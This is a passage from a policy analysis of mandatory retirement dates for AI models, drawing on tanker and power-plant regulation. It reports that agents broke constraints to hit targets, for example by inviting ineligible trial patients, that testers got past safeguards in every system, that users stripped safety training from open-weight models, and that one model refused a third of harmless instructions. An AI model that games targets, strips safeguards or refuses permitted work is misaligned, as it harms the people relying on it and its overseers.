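The single-hull law that Maritrans challenged had the same limitation for some ships. In *Double-Hull Tanker Legislation* (1998), the National Academies expected owners to scrap many tankers in international trade before the legal dates if past trends continued. Ships carrying oil between American ports lasted much longer. The National Academies' *Domestic (Jones Act) Tanker Trade* reported that fewer than 45 per cent of the US-flag tankers scrapped between 1990 and 1995 were 35 years old or younger, whereas the law would retire more than 80 per cent of the fleet before they reached that age. It estimated that replacing domestic vessels early would cost up to $1.5 billion.

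The AI systems most like those domestic ships are probably models built into products, used in government systems or run on customers' own servers. A provider's retirement date may not apply to them, and their owners may keep running them for years because they still work, so a legal deadline could make a large difference. But a bad replacement could also do the most damage in these systems. There seem to be no public figures on how many old models are still used in these ways, so a legislature would need an inventory before it could estimate the benefit.

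### What a law can do about open weights

A law can make companies stop hosting an open-weight model or using it commercially, but it cannot recall existing copies. Developers cannot make users install a fix, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says developers also cannot monitor what people do with the model or trace misuse to its source. A regulator therefore could not get from them the figures needed to judge whether withdrawal would reduce risk.

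10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) provides the best count of altered copies. Between January 2024 and March 2026, people published 3,471 models on the sharing site Hugging Face after deliberately removing their safety training. Others repackaged these into 8,164 further copies. The account behind 11 per cent of the copies has since disappeared from the site along with its models, but this left most of the supply still available. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such models, and classed a quarter of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could serve lawful or harmful purposes.

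These figures count published files and programs, which an AI model sorted. They don't measure how many people use the altered models or how much harm results. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes more generally that the spread, use and effects of open models are hard to measure.

Taking models off the main download sites would still have some effect. The number of new applications tracked how easy the models were to install more closely than how many models existed, and 43 per cent of the applications mentioned a single download service, Ollama. If Ollama dropped a model, casual developers might give up, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it, especially since many of these models are small enough to run on a laptop. A ban could therefore mostly stop lawful use while much of the misuse continued.

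### Safety tests of older and newer models

In the broadest comparison, newer models were generally safer. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot, gave each one 270 harmful instructions, and recorded how often the response violated a code of medical ethics. The models came out between January 2024 and April 2026. The rank correlation between release date and violations was −0.61, where −1 would mean that every model was safer than all those before it. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from January 2024 violated the code 93 per cent of the time.

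Some of that pattern probably reflects the mix of proprietary and open-weight models. The median violation rate was 23.7 per cent for proprietary models and 72.8 per cent for open-weight ones. Within each group the correlation with release date was weaker, at −0.40 and −0.46 respectively, so age explained about 16 and 21 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The improvement was steadier for Claude and GPT models than for Gemini and Qwen.

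Tests of AI agents give a less favourable picture. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models 40 office-style tasks, each with a target that was hard to meet honestly. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial when only 30 qualified. The study, since updated with models from 2026, compares nine newer models with their predecessors. Misconduct fell in five pairs and rose in four, and the average rose slightly, from 31.5 to 32.8 per cent of runs.

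GPT's misconduct rate rose from 6.3 to 21.2 per cent between versions 5.1 and 5.5, and Grok's rose from 40 to 62.8 per cent. These were the only changes in rate too large to attribute to chance. Gemini Pro's rate fell from 55.6 to 43.8 per cent, which could be chance, but its misconduct became clearly less severe.

The older models in that study all date from 2025, so the age gaps between models are shorter than the two years a retirement law might allow. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) compares models further apart in age, for one kind of misuse. GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses on an average of 3.2 out of nine tasks, compared with 1.9 for GPT-4 Turbo, which is about two years older.

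Other comparisons gave mixed results. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), attempts to get harmful answers from Google's Gemma models succeeded 19 per cent of the time with the second generation, 34 per cent with the third and 12 per cent with the fourth. With only three runs per model, the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) compared eight releases and found that harmful responses were more common in the newer GPT and Claude models and less common in the newer Pixtral and Qwen models. The Claude models were still the safest of the four families.

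The Gemma study gives one reason for turnover that holds even if newer models are no safer. Attacks that worked on one generation worked on another less than 8 per cent of the time, so retiring a model makes attackers develop new attacks.

### Better safeguards on a more capable model

Greater model ability can cancel out better safeguards. The UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, said that safeguards were improving but that testers could still get around them in every system they had tried. Over the same period, models became much more useful to attackers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that they could complete apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks about half the time, up from just over 10 per cent in early 2024.

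Suppose an old model's safeguards fail on 30 per cent of malicious requests, and the model then completes 10 per cent of those requests. Three malicious requests in 100 succeed. If a newer model's safeguards fail on only 10 per cent, but the model completes half of those requests, five in 100 succeed.

But the newer model is on sale whether or not a law retires the old one. An attacker who can use either will already choose the newer one, so retiring the old model prevents very little of this misuse. Retirement would help if the old model were the attacker's best option, for example if its safeguards were so weak that eight in 100 requests succeeded.

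Open-weight models narrow that opportunity. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by six months to a year. By the time a hosted model is two years old, an attacker can probably download one at least as capable and remove its safeguards. Scheduled withdrawal would therefore do little against skilled attackers, though it might stop some who rely on a convenient hosted service.

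Accidents are different because ordinary customers do switch models when they have to. Whether withdrawal reduces accidents therefore depends on whether the replacement makes fewer serious mistakes in the same job. A newer model may also refuse more legitimate requests. Nakao and Takemoto found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused about a third of harmless instructions, and those refusals could have hurt patients if the robot had been real.

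### Age or a test result as the trigger

A model's release date is some evidence of its safety, but a regulator can often get better evidence by testing the model. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that safety behaviour varied less between generations of a model family than between families, which suggests that knowing the developer may help more than knowing the date. Nakao and Takemoto found almost no family effect among open-weight models after accounting for size and date, but they compared only four families and called the result suggestive.

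Suppose a market has ten models over two years old, six of them unsafe, and ten newer ones, three of them unsafe. A two-year age limit would remove six unsafe models and four safe ones, and leave three unsafe models on sale. A safety test that is right 90 per cent of the time would remove about eight of the nine unsafe models and wrongly remove about one of the eleven safe ones.

Real tests may be less accurate than that, because a provider can tune a model to pass and a test of one danger may miss others. Li and colleagues say their benchmark cannot certify a model as generally safe. An age limit is harder to game than a test and much cheaper to apply.

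The single-hull law shows the drawback of relying on a rough category. It banned later single-hull tankers, which kept ballast water separate from oil, along with older designs that spilled more. DeCola (2009), in *A Review of Double Hull Tanker Oil Spill Prevention Considerations*, reported that the later tankers seemed to spill about as little as double-hull ones, although the data were limited.

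It would probably be best to retest AI models when they reach a set age and withdraw those that fail. An old model that nobody is willing to test could be withdrawn on the scheduled date.

### Oil spills after the single-hull law

Spills fell steeply after Congress passed the law in 1990. A Coast Guard admiral told a 2003 Senate Commerce Committee hearing that 9.7 gallons had spilled per million shipped in 1990, and 2.7 gallons in 1999 (*Phase-Out of Single-Hull Tank Vessels*, 2006). When the phase-out ended in 2015, the barge operators' trade association said that tank barge spills had fallen by 99.6 per cent (WorkBoat, *AWO says single hull phaseout was a success*).

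The National Academies concluded that the hull rule had not caused the early part of that fall, between 1991 and 1995, because no vessels had to be retired until 1995. They attributed much of it to other changes, including inspections and the heavier liability that the same law imposed on shipowners.

Homan and Steiner (2008), in *OPA 90's impact at reducing oil spills*, tried to separate the effect of double hulls from that of the law's other measures. They modelled the number of spills in US waters from 1976 to 2004, allowing for oil traffic, the number and size of tankers and the price of oil. Liability and the other measures unrelated to hulls were associated with about 63 per cent fewer spills a year of over 10,000 gallons. Double hulls also seemed to help. In the annual figures, each ten-percentage-point rise in the double-hulled share of the fleet was associated with about 17 per cent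 fewer large spills.

The evidence for hulls was less consistent. Their effect was significant in three of the four main models, but not in the one that used quarterly data on large spills. Homan and Steiner also used figures for the world tanker fleet because complete American figures did not exist, and their estimate for liability would also include the effect of anything else that changed in 1991. Still, it is reasonable to conclude that the phase-out helped and that liability probably did more, at least at first. A legislature regulating AI might likewise reduce harm more by making companies pay for accidents than by setting retirement dates.

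The replacements also had problems. The National Academies analysed 19 double-hull designs that complied with the rules and found that four could become unstable during loading or unloading. Tankers with a single cargo tank across their width would lose about twice as much oil on average as better-divided double-hull tankers, and in the worst accidents they did less well than some single-hull ships. A retirement law that does not address the quality of replacements could also lead to flawed ones.

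Exemptions weakened the schedule too. Single-hull tankers could keep unloading at a deepwater port or in certain zones more than 60 miles offshore until 2015. The National Academies found that this exemption and an international rule that let older ships sail longer had "virtually nullified" the age limit for many of the largest tankers. Tankers restricted in one country could also go to another. When Spain restricted single-hull tankers in 2002, the Senate Commerce Committee received a newspaper article headlined "Spanish ban sends single-hull Elcano ship to U.S."

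There was little left to ban by the last deadline for single-hull oil tankers. Helton (2014) wrote in *A Final Farewell to Single-Hull Oil Tankers* that the remaining ships were at the end of their working lives. Long grace periods are easier to defend as fair, but they also reduce the harm that the final deadline can prevent.

### Power plants that stayed open

The US Clean Air Act required new coal plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted existing plants, with no deadline for them to comply. Hsu (2006) described two reasons for the exemption. A sudden change would upset owners' expectations, and it is cheaper to add controls while building a plant than afterwards.

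Nash and Revesz (2007), in *Grandfathering and Environmental Regulation*, argued that the exemption gave owners a reason to run old plants longer than they would have with no environmental rules. The incentive grew if owners could modernise the plants without meeting the new standard. Bushnell and Wolfram (2006), in *The Economic Effects of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, noted that total pollution could rise in the short run, because companies might also use their dirtiest plants more.

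Later data support this. In *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (2025), Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues compared boilers using a new dataset of state pollution rules. They found that the exemption cut a boiler's chance of retiring in a given year by 2.4 percentage points, or 60 per cent, and added about 1,150 hours of operation a year. They estimated the damage from the extra sulphur dioxide at up to $2.5 billion a year. The retirement figures imply that about 4 per cent of boilers would have retired each year without the exemption, compared with 1.6 per cent with it. If those rates held, 44 per cent of the boilers would still be running after 20 years without the exemption, and 72 per cent with it.

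AI models probably would not stay in service for decades in the same way, because customers want better ones and providers need the chips. But a law that required costly tests for new models and not for old ones would tend to keep old models in service longer, particularly in embedded and on-premises systems. Lawmakers could address this by setting a retirement date or by applying the same safety standard to all models, which would avoid favouring either old or new ones.

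Huber (2019) warned that overly generous relief for existing assets can, in extreme cases, leave more pollution than if the government had never changed the rules. Routine hardship extensions for AI models could likewise leave more risk than having no withdrawal schedule. Established companies may lobby for such relief because strict rules for newcomers protect them from competition. Grist's *Moving beyond vintage differentiated regulation* made this point about factories.

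### How a schedule could fail

The effects and remedies in this table are inferences, partly from the tankers and power plants.

| What goes wrong | Effect on the risk avoided | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The provider renames the old model or alters it slightly | Falls towards zero | Define a model by its weights and cover modified copies |
| The provider rushes out a successor | Falls, and may become negative | Make the successor pass the same safety test |
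| Customers use the old model heavily before the deadline | Falls, because harm comes earlier | Bar new customers and high-risk uses in the final months |
| Customers move to unregulated models | Falls, and may become negative | Delay the deadline until a suitable replacement is on sale |
| Officials do not enforce the date | Falls to zero, or below if honest companies still bear the cost and risk of switching | Inspect providers' records and set penalties above the likely profit |

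Renaming may cause the most litigation, because providers update models constantly and a court would have to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Nash and Revesz recount that the Environmental Protection Agency spent from 1970 to 2002 working out which changes to an old plant made it subject to the rules for new ones. For AI, the law could presume that an updated model is still the same model unless the provider has retrained it substantially or shown that it passes the current test. The presumption should not stop the provider from fixing security flaws in the meantime.

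Withdrawing a model could increase risk if enough customers move to a less safe one. Suppose a retiring hosted model fails 35 per cent of safety tests and its successor fails 20 per cent. If the customers who leave choose an open-weight model that fails 72.8 per cent of the time, the median in the hospital robot study, the average failure rate rises above the original 35 per cent once more than about 28 per cent of use moves to that model. Only 8 per cent of code changes in Kim's data switched to a different provider, but a small provider's customers would be more likely to leave.

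An inspector can check whether requests for a retired model fail, but a provider could still be running the old weights under a new name. To detect this, the inspector could compare the successor's answers with a stored sample from the old model and audit the provider's server records. Fines also have to reflect the chance of getting caught. If a provider could earn $12 million from a year of illegal service and officials would catch it one time in four, the fine would have to exceed $48 million to remove the incentive.

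### What a regulator should measure

The regulator should start collecting data at least a year before the first deadline. It needs to know how much people use each model and for what, how the model performs on a fixed set of safety tests, and which serious incidents involve it. The National Academies had trouble assessing the hull rule because the Coast Guard's spill data were hard to obtain and inconsistent from year to year. They recommended that the database also record the causes of spills.

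Incident rates are more useful than totals for judging risk, because totals can rise just from heavier use. MarineLink's *Towing Industry Safety* describes how the Coast Guard and the barge industry track gallons spilled per million gallons transported. An AI regulator could count serious incidents per billion requests, and report separately on high-risk uses such as medicine.

Even well-measured rates can mislead when accidents are rare. Tank barges spilled 2.68 gallons per million in 2014, and most of that came from one collision near Houston, according to WorkBoat's *Coast Guard tow report shows OPA 90 benefit*. If a group of AI models causes an average of five serious incidents a year, chance alone will produce three or fewer in about one year out of four, so a regulator would learn very little from seeing the number fall from five to three after a deadline. It should also track things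 that change sooner and more often, such as test failures, near misses and errors during the switch.

After the deadline, the regulator most needs to find out where the customers went. It should survey a sample of them, including those that left for open-weight models, and run the same tests on the models they now use. It should also keep using the old test set alongside any new one, or it will not be able to compare the two generations of models.

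Staggered deadlines would make the results easier to interpret. If the law covered customer-service models a year before coding models, the regulator could compare the two groups during that year. It should not introduce new liability rules for only one group during that period, since that would recreate the problem Homan and Steiner faced. If the replacement customer-service models turned out to be no safer than the old ones, the legislature could cancel the second deadline before users of coding models had to switch.
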